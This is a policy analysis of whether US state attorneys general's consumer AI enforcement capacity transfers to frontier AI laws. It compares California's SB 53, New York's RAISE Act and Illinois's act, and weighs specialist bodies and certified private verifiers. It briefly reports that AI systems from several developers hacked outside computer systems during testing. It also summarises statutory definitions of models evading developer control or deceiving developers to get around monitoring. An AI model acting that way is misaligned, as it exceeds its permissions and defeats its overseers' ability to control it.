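# Whether enforcement capacity built for consumer AI laws transfers to frontier AI oversight

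## The two kinds of state AI law and who enforces them

Every US state has an attorney general, the state's chief lawyer. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, including California, New York and Illinois. The attorney general's office defends the state in court, advises its agencies and sues companies on behalf of the public. Attorneys general have become the main enforcers of state AI law through their role in suing companies.

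State attorneys general work with two kinds of AI law. Consumer AI laws protect people from discrimination, deception, privacy violations or unsafe products. Some are new statutes about AI, but many are old consumer protection or civil rights statutes that lawyers apply to companies that use AI. Frontier AI laws require the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to disclose how they handle catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model helps cause mass casualties or very large damage. Attorneys general have decades of practice with consumer law, but the oldest frontier AI law took effect only in January 2026.

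### Consumer law applied to AI

A consumer case usually starts with complaints, a tip or a news story. The office's lawyers then demand documents and sworn answers, often by subpoena, a legally binding order. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served one on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 29 September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Many companies settle around this point. If one doesn't, the office can sue, and a judge decides whether to order penalties, refunds or a change of conduct.

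Every state forbids deceptive business practices, and deception is one of the accusations in the suit Bonta later filed against OpenAI in mid-November. According to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the state alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

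In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender, in a discrimination case. The office alleged that Earnest's automated underwriting put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, partly because the model counted the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. In a privacy case, Texas used its biometric data law against Meta, alleging that the company's software had scanned faces in users' photographs without their informed consent. Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay $1.4 billion.

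The lender and the photo software had already affected identifiable people when the state stepped in. A developer can break a frontier AI law before anyone is harmed, by failing to publish a required document or by ignoring its own safety rules.

### Three frontier AI laws

California legislated first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53's duties began on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended, final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

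Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its new requirement is that developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The whistleblower duties and a disclosure statement that developers file with the state take effect on 1 January 2027, and the requirements for safety frameworks and audits follow on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). So in early December 2026, only California has a frontier AI law that it can enforce.

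Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credit SB 53 with inspiring the other two laws. Most of the definitions are almost word for word the same in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

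Under all three, a frontier developer is one that trains, or has begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a count that includes later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things:

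- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage.

Most of the requirements apply to large developers. Each must publish and follow a safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the statutes) that describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company treats a capability as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside testers, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every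 year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

Every frontier developer also publishes a transparency report with each new model, covering basics such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

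Large developers send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Reports of critical safety incidents are also confidential.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
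| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
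| Recipient of internal-use risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services | Same office | Emergency management agency |
| Power to make rules | Office of Emergency Services, on one narrow point | Same office, broad | No general clause |
| Power to sue for penalties | Attorney general only | Attorney general | Attorney general only |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
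| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Charge on developers for running costs | No | Yes | Yes |

There are four kinds of critical safety incident. Three are theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in by an AI system that hurts nobody and costs less than $1 billion would usually not qualify. For example, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI.

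The penalties are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large, and $3 million is 0.6%. California cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025), and New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

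These penalty clauses also apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents too, but the clauses set no fine if they fail to.

### Who receives reports, who makes rules and who can sue

California gives these jobs to different offices. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, receives the confidential reports. It has put the reporting portal in its cybersecurity centre and opened it to the public as well as developers, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports and may pass them on to other parts of government. Only the attorney general can sue, and SB 53 does not require Cal OES to send the attorney general anything.

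The attorney general does have one way to receive reports directly. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may report dangers or violations to the attorney general, and SB 53 protects them from retaliation. They can call a whistleblower hotline that the office already ran for corporate wrongdoing in general. The state must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review of the call, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

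California's frontier AI law gives state agencies almost no power to make rules. The emergency office may designate federal incident-reporting standards that a developer can follow instead of the state's. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions in a yearly report to the legislature. An earlier draft let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power. So if it is unclear what a compliant framework looks like, the attorney general's main way to settle the question is to sue.

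New York gives its specialist office much more power. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will administer the RAISE Act. It may write any rules it needs to implement the act, and may consider further reporting duties, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks directly. It must also consider forwarding incident reports and risk summaries to the attorney general, but it decides whether to do so.

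The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new office will itself enforce the provisions on disclosure statements, in which large developers name their owners and contact people. A large developer must have a current statement on file to build or operate a frontier model in New York. After a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement. The attorney general enforces the law's other provisions through the courts.

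The Illinois attorney general has more direct access to information. Incident reports go to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security at the same time. Both offices must review them, and both also receive a redacted copy of each audit report. The emergency agency collects the disclosure statements and can impose the same $1,000-a-day penalty as in New York, but the Illinois General Assembly did not give it a general rulemaking power like the one in New York's law.

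### What enforcement capacity consists of

Whether an office can use these powers depends on its enforcement capacity, which has six parts: legal powers, lawyers and investigators, technical staff, channels for receiving information, secure handling of secrets, and money. Considering each part separately is useful because an office may have plenty of one and almost none of another.

Legal powers are the rights to demand evidence and to go to court. The frontier AI laws add new grounds for suing but do not let state officials enter a developer's premises or test its models, so an attorney general who wants evidence has to rely on subpoenas and the office's other general tools. Lawyers and investigators, whom attorneys general already employ for consumer work, turn the evidence into a case.

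None of the three statutes requires an enforcer to hire technologists, meaning employees who examine systems and evidence for the lawyers. Illinois does require the private auditor to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

Offices receive information through the portals and hotlines. An office without them has to rely on news reports or on whoever chooses to complain. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so it has one fewer channel than California and Illinois.

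Agencies need to protect reports on unreleased models because they may describe weaknesses that a thief or a hostile government would like to know about. California restricts reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to see them, and exempts them from public records requests. New York and Illinois have similar provisions. The statutes leave agencies to decide how to secure their computers against capable intruders, which costs much more than writing these provisions.

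New York and Illinois will divide the cost of administering their laws among the large developers. Illinois also pays any penalties into an attorney general's fund. California's SB 53 does not charge developers for administration, so the state's enforcers depend on other funds.

### Completeness, consistency and adequacy

The capacity a state needs depends on how deep its review goes. In a completeness check, the reviewer checks whether a required disclosure exists and covers every subject the law lists. If a developer publishes a safety framework that omits the security of model weights, anyone can spot the gap by comparing the framework with the statute's ten subjects.

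In a consistency check, the reviewer asks whether the disclosure is true and whether the company did what it said. If the company promised in its framework to have outsiders test each model before every release, an investigator checks contracts, test logs and emails to see whether the testers ever received the model.

Making an adequacy judgment means deciding whether the risk is low enough and the safeguards are good enough. For instance, someone would have to decide whether the filters meant to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon would hold against a determined user, and whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

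SB 53 lets the state check for completeness and consistency. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish a compliant document or report an incident, if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, or if it breaks its own framework. The statute leaves adequacy to the developer, whose framework must describe how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before it releases a model. A company that publishes a weak framework and follows it has therefore complied. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures.

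Legislators had a reason to stop at mandatory transparency. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that this is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

New York also checks only for completeness and consistency, though its completeness check is somewhat stricter because a framework must describe the ten subjects "in detail", a phrase California's law omits. The new office can also demand more information over time. Its yearly report may include anything it considers relevant to frontier model safety, so it could publish an opinion on whether safeguards are good enough, but the act sets no penalty for falling short of that opinion.

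Illinois has the same two checks but assigns much of the work to the auditor. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviation and assesses the company's internal controls. State officials can then work from a redacted version of the audit report. California's SB 53 also once included an audit requirement, starting in 2030, but legislators dropped it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California returned to outside verification in separate laws in 2026.

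Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the California model more ambitiously, as empowering government to verify companies' claims about risk and about how well their practices work. The text partly supports this, because a consistency check can raise hard technical questions. If a developer states that its model cannot give expert-level help with a biological weapon, the attorney general needs evidence of the model's capabilities to prove the statement false. The company's own test results might be enough. If they are missing or ambiguous, somebody has to run a capability evaluation, a test of whether the model can give that help.

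Even then the state might lose, because all three frontier AI laws excuse a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. To answer that defence, the state's lawyers would have to show what a careful developer would have known about the model at the time. By contrast, the state does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone under California's unfair competition law or New York's general ban on deceptive practices.

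## Two opposing views: use existing enforcers or build specialist bodies

To defeat a good-faith defence, a state needs someone who understands the model at issue. People who track these laws disagree about where that person should work. Some want attorneys general to enforce frontier AI laws through their existing offices, adding technical staff over time. Others want a specialist state or federal body whose staff can test models, or at least find flaws in a company's own tests.

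Few people hold either view in pure form, and New York has acted on both. Its legislature created the specialist office in the Department of Financial Services. Its attorney general, Letitia James, then announced her own AI unit in November 2026.

### The case for existing enforcers

New York Attorney General James called her new unit the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET, and said it "will lead the way in ensuring AI and other emerging technology are developed safely". StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, help enforce laws on chatbots and on intimate images made with AI, and lend technical expertise to the office's other investigations. *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026) places the unit in the office's Economic Justice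 Division, where the unit's head, Cristy Phillips, was special counsel. Given this arrangement, James probably does not think frontier cases need a completely different kind of office.

The main argument for the arrangement is that frontier AI laws largely require developers to keep their promises. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act with Senator Andrew Gounardes, said that many big developers had volunteered to write safety plans, but "there is currently no legal requirement that they have such plans" or that they follow them. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* quotes his statement.

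Lawyers who bring deception cases already know how to prove what a company told people, what it did, and whether the difference mattered. In 2024 the Texas attorney general used the state's ordinary deceptive practices law to investigate a healthcare company over its claims about a generative AI product (Frankel, Chandler and colleagues, 2026, *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2*). Lawyers could prove in much the same way that a frontier developer had skipped a test it promised to run. The argument for using existing enforcers is weaker when the company's statement is about what a model can do, because emails won't show whether the statement was true if the company never ran a good test.

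Frankel and colleagues also note that attorneys general can use subpoenas and general consumer law without waiting for legislators to agree on standards for AI. Federal agencies have similar powers but divide the work by sector, which slows them down. Frankel and colleagues are lawyers at Benesch, a firm that advises companies on how to prepare for these investigations, so they have some reason to overstate the threat. Still, the powers are real, and attorneys general acted early on data privacy, which was once new to them too.

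Attorneys general can also pool their work in multistate cases, where several offices share information and investigate together, and a settlement may bind the company nationwide. A bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general has written to the major AI companies about children's safety. Pooling is particularly useful when technologists are scarce, because one state's expert can serve several states. For now, other states could join a California frontier case only by using their own consumer laws. Joint cases should become easier once the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

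Supporters of using existing enforcers have a fairly good answer to the complaint that lawyers don't understand frontier models. Lawyers don't understand medicine or bridge design either, so they hire expert witnesses when a case depends on those subjects.

Expert witnesses can help once there is a case, but they don't read a developer's quarterly risk summaries and notice that something is missing. Independent experts may also be hard to find because, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge, developers hold much of the relevant expertise. Two contributors to that report now work for developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, is at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, is at OpenAI. But another of its writers, Michael Chen, went to Cal OES.

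Many attorneys general are elected, and Frankel and colleagues think this pushes them to act on AI harms that the public cares about. In April 2026, for example, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into an AI company over its chatbot's alleged part in a violent incident. Elections give attorneys general less reason to work on catastrophic risk, because they could spend years carefully checking safety frameworks without preventing anything voters would hear about.

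One advantage of existing offices is that people already know how to reach them. Illinois lets employees covered by its frontier AI law call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. But hotline staff will still need to recognize when a tip about model weights is urgent.

The technical skill the office needs depends on how deep its review has to go. John Bailey, who wrote the AEI comparison of the three laws, defends mandatory transparency partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. If states require only transparency, no official has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and ordinary investigators can do a large share of the work.

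Some people who want the attorney general to do this work admit that the office wasn't ready for it. California state senator Jerry McNerney wrote in 2025 that "our state institutions lack the capacity and expertise to fully understand these powerful technologies". He proposed building that expertise inside the attorney general's office. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025), the bill would have required the attorney general to designate an AI team, recruit or train technical staff, work with universities and report to the legislature every year. It passed the state Senate 35–0 and had no registered opposition by its Assembly hearing in July 2025. On McNerney's account, the legal powers carry over to AI, but the state has to acquire the skills.

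### The case for a specialist body

Jake Taylor established the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates advanced AI models, and now runs the company Axiomatic AI. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) writes that "AI capabilities are growing rapidly, but the capacity to check these systems is not." Taylor's examples come from the summer of 2026, when it emerged that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked outside computer systems during testing. An office that can't test models depends on others to find and report such behaviour.

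Taylor wants public, standardized testing tools. These would help a specialist body, but they might help an attorney general even more. If the tools were good enough and came with agreed benchmarks, a small technical team could use them without inventing its own tests, so specialists are needed most while no such tools exist.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) criticizes the California arrangement more directly. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), ARI objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. It expects enforcement to rely on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General", and therefore to reach only fairly egregious violations.

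This fairly describes the position of California's attorney general, since Cal OES doesn't have to pass on the confidential reports it receives. It is less accurate for the states as a group, because New York's rulemaking power and Illinois's yearly audits fill some of the gap.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also complains that a company can comply with SB 53 by promising very little, or drop a promise it regrets by publishing a new framework. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) returns to this problem and says that all three leading developers had walked back or worked around their own safety commitments over the previous two years. ARI wants adequacy judgments, with government setting mandatory standards and making sure that someone tests models against them before release.

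An attorney general's office would struggle to judge frontier AI safety claims, such as a company's claim that its model gives no real help with a biological weapon. A reviewer has to know whether the testers asked the right questions and how hard they tried to get around the safeguards. Few lawyers or general-purpose technologists can judge this.

Secrecy is another argument for specialist bodies. A convincing demonstration that a model can help someone build a weapon may itself help someone build one, and some of the knowledge needed to judge it may be classified. A federal body can employ people with security clearances much more easily than a state consumer protection office can. But many consistency cases wouldn't involve such material. A state doesn't need classified information to show that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, and judges can seal trade secrets.

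Legislators seem to have found the case for a separate body partly persuasive. The mid-2025 versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have sent incident reports to the attorney general, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but the final versions send them to other offices.

In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the bill's sponsors listed the "new, dedicated office" among the protections that go beyond California's. However, both states' attorneys general kept their power to sue. Cal OES, a disaster agency, also had to acquire AI expertise.

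Some critics distrust the attorney general for reasons that have little to do with skill. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, complained that the version of the RAISE Act passed in June 2025 gave the office "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counts as an unreasonable risk, with no metrics or probability thresholds. Even under that version, a judge would have had to agree before a company paid a penalty, and the final version, from March 2026, contains no test of unreasonable risk.

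Reason's objection would apply again if a state started making adequacy judgments, even through a specialist office. Reason objects to any agency officials deciding what level of risk is acceptable, so replacing lawyers with scientists would improve the technical work but would not answer the democratic objection.

The R Street Institute, another think tank that favours light regulation, questions in *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* whether public enforcers have the "institutional capacity to take on such technical and wide-reaching work". It was referring to enforcement of AB 1018, a California consumer AI bill that would have regulated automated decisions. R Street also cites Colorado, which delayed its own AI act, as a warning about passing laws that a state can't carry out. If R Street is right, states have little consumer AI capacity to transfer. That would weaken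 the case for relying on existing enforcers, although a new specialist body would start with even less capacity.

### How California proposed a frontier division and dropped it

California tried to create a specialist body in 2024. An early version of SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced on 7 February, would have set up a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* lists the division's main jobs as reviewing developers' annual certifications, advising the attorney general on possible violations and issuing safety standards. The division could also write rules for open-source AI and advise the governor on which AI events might justify a state of emergency, according to *California Dreamin* (2024), a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner.

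The division needed experts because SB 1047 went much further than SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Somebody would have had to make an adequacy judgment about when a risk was unreasonable.

By the time the Assembly's privacy committee analysed the bill, the division had moved to the state's Government Operations Agency. The committee proposed putting it under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models, while the attorney general would enforce the law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*.

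In mid-August 2024, Wiener removed the division. Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that stakeholders had worried about "excessive institutional overhead". According to Maginative's *California's AI Regulation Bill Heads to Assembly Vote After Major Amendments*, other critics had complained that the division would lack the expertise to regulate such a fast-moving field. The complaint about expertise is a problem for supporters of a specialist body, because a new agency has no specialists until it hires them.

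The Government Operations Agency took over the three duties that Calvin considers most important: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors. The board was kept and grew from five members to nine, with more expertise in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. It would have had to approve the agency's regulations before they took effect.

Much of the division's other work went to the attorney general. Under the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), developers would have sent the attorney general their statements of compliance, incident reports and redacted safety plans. The attorney general could also have asked for the unredacted plans and audit reports, which SB 53 does not provide for. But Wiener's August amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so the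 attorney general could not have fined a company just for breaking its own safety plan.

The Assembly passed this version on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. The bill assigned enforcement to lawyers and technical rules to an agency with an expert board. That arrangement is closer to New York's current one than to SB 53's.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September. CCIA, a technology industry association, reports in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that the governor considered the bill too broad and not properly based on risk. SB 1047 covered models according to the computing power and money used to train them, regardless of how people used them. Neither objection is about the Frontier Model Division, which Wiener had removed about six weeks earlier, so the veto is weak evidence on whether California should have a specialist body. The August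 amendments are better evidence, and they suggest that the division's opponents disliked the cost and bureaucracy at least as much as the idea of expert review.

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a study from a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Cuéllar. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It warned that "Transparency alone is insufficient", a passage ARI often quotes, and compared AI with tobacco, where companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law with the transparency requirements but without an expert board. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), concludes that the heaviest state proposals have failed while more moderate ones have become law.

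### The case for federal expertise

Perhaps the best argument for putting the experts in the federal government is that it would be wasteful for each state to build a laboratory to test the same models. By mid-2026, according to CSIS, CAISI already had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. None of the three state laws gives a state office that kind of access.

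Americans for Responsible Innovation would build on this. It argues that the government must supply independent assurance at first because no private market for it exists yet. It also wants developers to file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated AI research, since faster research could make any fixed safety standard out of date.

ARI would let a strong enough federal law override state law, but only on a narrow set of federal functions, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. The group treats cybersecurity, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction as the areas with a clear national security connection. States would keep the rest, including consumer AI law. This division implies that consumer enforcement capacity mostly shouldn't have to transfer to frontier AI oversight.

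A congressional discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI and move it out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Institute for Law & AI describes CAISI's new role as "quasi-regulatory" because it would administer transparency rules like California's and a system of outside auditors. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders.

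A specialist body's expertise doesn't by itself make companies comply. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the federal risk assessment framework in Executive Order 14409 is voluntary and that the law provides no real punishment for a company that departs from it. Without enforcement power, a specialist body can only advise developers, whereas an attorney general can take them to court even without AI experts on staff.

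The federal government's conduct in June 2026 also gives reason to doubt that officials will use the expertise they have. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said it had tested Fable with government officials and that they had assured it the model was safe. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the government then justified its action with verbal evidence and that nobody reported an expert-led evaluation. Cato calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". Defenders of federal expertise could reply that this is a reason to give CAISI clear legal duties, and ARI does want a rules-based procedure for restricting models.

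In November 2025, a bipartisan group of attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia urged congressional leaders not to block state AI laws. "Every state should be able to enact and enforce its own AI regulations," said James, who led the effort with colleagues from North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire, according to Carrier Management (2025). Their objection is mainly about who should have authority, and it doesn't show that the states have the skills.

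A compromise would be for CAISI to test the models and the states to sue, but a state can't order a federal agency to hand over its test results. California would have to rely on CAISI's cooperation or subpoena the developer's copy, and important parts of that copy could be classified.

### What the two sides disagree about

The biggest disagreement is about what level of review the law needs. If it is enough for companies to publish honest plans and follow them, existing enforcers seem sensible. If the state has to decide whether the plans are good enough, the case for specialists is very strong. Legislatures can't determine how much risk to accept from evidence about staffing, but they can use evidence to learn how often a seemingly simple question about whether a company told the truth turns into a hard question about what its model can do.

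It is also unclear whether states have built real capacity through consumer AI work. The record Frankel and colleagues describe consists mostly of investigations, guidance and letters, which show that attorneys general are willing to act but not that anyone in their offices has examined a model. Cases in which a state's own staff found a technical fault would be much better evidence that this capacity transfers.

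Both approaches depend on states being able to hire experts, unless those experts would work for the federal government. McNerney's team in the attorney general's office and New York's specialist office would compete with each other and with AI companies for many of the same people. Creating a new agency won't help if states can't recruit them.

The first frontier cases may be better evidence than any of these arguments. If California proves its allegations against OpenAI with internal documents and testimony, that would support those who trust existing enforcers. If the case stalls because nobody on the state's side can challenge OpenAI's account of its own models, advocates of specialist bodies will have their best example yet. A quick settlement would be less informative, because neither side would have had to prove anything about a model.

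## A third view: let certified outside bodies do the technical review

States would have less trouble finding experts if private organizations employed them. Some academics and advocates therefore want states to certify outside bodies that test models and inspect developers' safeguards. State officials would oversee these bodies, and attorneys general would still sue companies that break the law.

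California has adopted part of this idea. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a process for certifying independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an IVO or an auditor.

### The case for private verifiers

The idea comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who works on law and AI. *Regulatory Markets*, which she wrote with Jack Clark, proposes that governments require companies to buy regulatory services from government-licensed private regulators. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies such a regulator would examine.

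Under this plan, the government sets the goal, such as a maximum acceptable chance that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Private regulators compete to find good ways of testing whether models meet it, and each developer has to pay one of them. The government supervises the private regulators and can withdraw their licences.

Hadfield and Clark want to avoid both detailed government rules and standards written by the companies. Officials know less about the models than the companies do, so detailed rules are likely to be poor and soon out of date. But if companies write the standards, they end up deciding questions of value that Hadfield and Clark think belong to democratic governments.

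*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Hadfield's June 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, applies the argument to the state laws. Hadfield calls the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois progress, but argues that the public still relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose and that a few independent labs are "nowhere near the science serious oversight needs". Hadfield expects IVOs to help build that science because customers would pay them for better tests.

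Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, puts more weight on speed. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* compares AI with finance after the crash of 1929, when Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) but let stock exchanges keep regulating their members under the SEC's supervision. Fathom concludes that private governance "simply works". That conclusion seems too quick, because the SEC is a large specialist agency. The precedent supports relying on private bodies under a capable public supervisor, which California doesn't yet have for AI.

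Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813 and the 2025 bill to build an AI team inside the attorney general's office, so he evidently thought the state would benefit from both.

### How SB 813 is meant to work

Legislators changed who would certify the verifiers under SB 813. In an earlier version, the attorney general would have accredited them, and developers that met their standards would have been protected from lawsuits over harm. The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, a podcast episode with Hadfield and Fathom's Andrew Freedman, presents that protection as part of the bargain.

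By July 2026 the bill had a seven-member commission instead, with a seat for the attorney general. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the commission would have written two kinds of standard, one for minimum legal compliance and a tougher one for safety. A model could have met the tougher standard only if its risk was at an appropriate level, so verifiers would have judged adequacy under criteria set by the state. Technology trade associations opposed the bill.

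The final law contains no commission, no state-written safety standards and no liability shield. It gives the job to the Government Operations Agency, the same agency that would have written the rules under SB 1047. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lays out the process:

1. The agency publishes application requirements and criteria by 1 January 2028. It must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.
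2. An AI auditor applies, describing its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it wants to use.
3. The agency considers whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses.
4. Once certified, the IVO works for whichever clients choose to hire it.
5. After its first year, the IVO sends an annual report to the agency and the legislature.
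6. The agency can suspend or end a certification, for instance over conflicts of interest, false statements or lapses in cybersecurity.

SB 813 doesn't list what an IVO must examine. One IVO might test whether a model can help with a weapon, while another might look at how a chatbot treats children. The law sets a date for the criteria but not for the first certification.

The state will also receive little information about developers. An IVO's annual report covers its methods, changes in its funding and governance, and updates to its application, but it doesn't have to include findings about any developer. Illinois, by contrast, will receive redacted copies of the audits it requires.

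An IVO can accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. The IVO must be operationally independent of the company, and the company must not control the IVO's conclusions.

A developer might still volunteer, because if someone later sues over harm, courts must treat an audit under the new standards as relevant, though not conclusive. Supporters also hope that certification will help a market develop. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes the law as potentially the first state framework designed to support a group of independent evaluators.

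Other governments have gone further or are considering it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has set up a pilot in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, according to the Institute for Law & AI's essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Because the pilot asks a consumer agency to judge the verifiers, it is about as direct a test of whether enforcement capacity transfers as any state has planned.

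### One registry for discrimination and frontier safety audits

AB 1405 applies to auditors whether or not they become IVOs. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a "covered AI audit" assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law. The definition doesn't single out a particular law.

On a plain reading, that includes both discrimination audits and frontier safety audits. A company needs controls on its hiring software to comply with California's civil rights law, and a large frontier developer needs the safeguards it promised in its safety framework to comply with SB 53. Auditors of either kind would join the same registry and follow the same rules.

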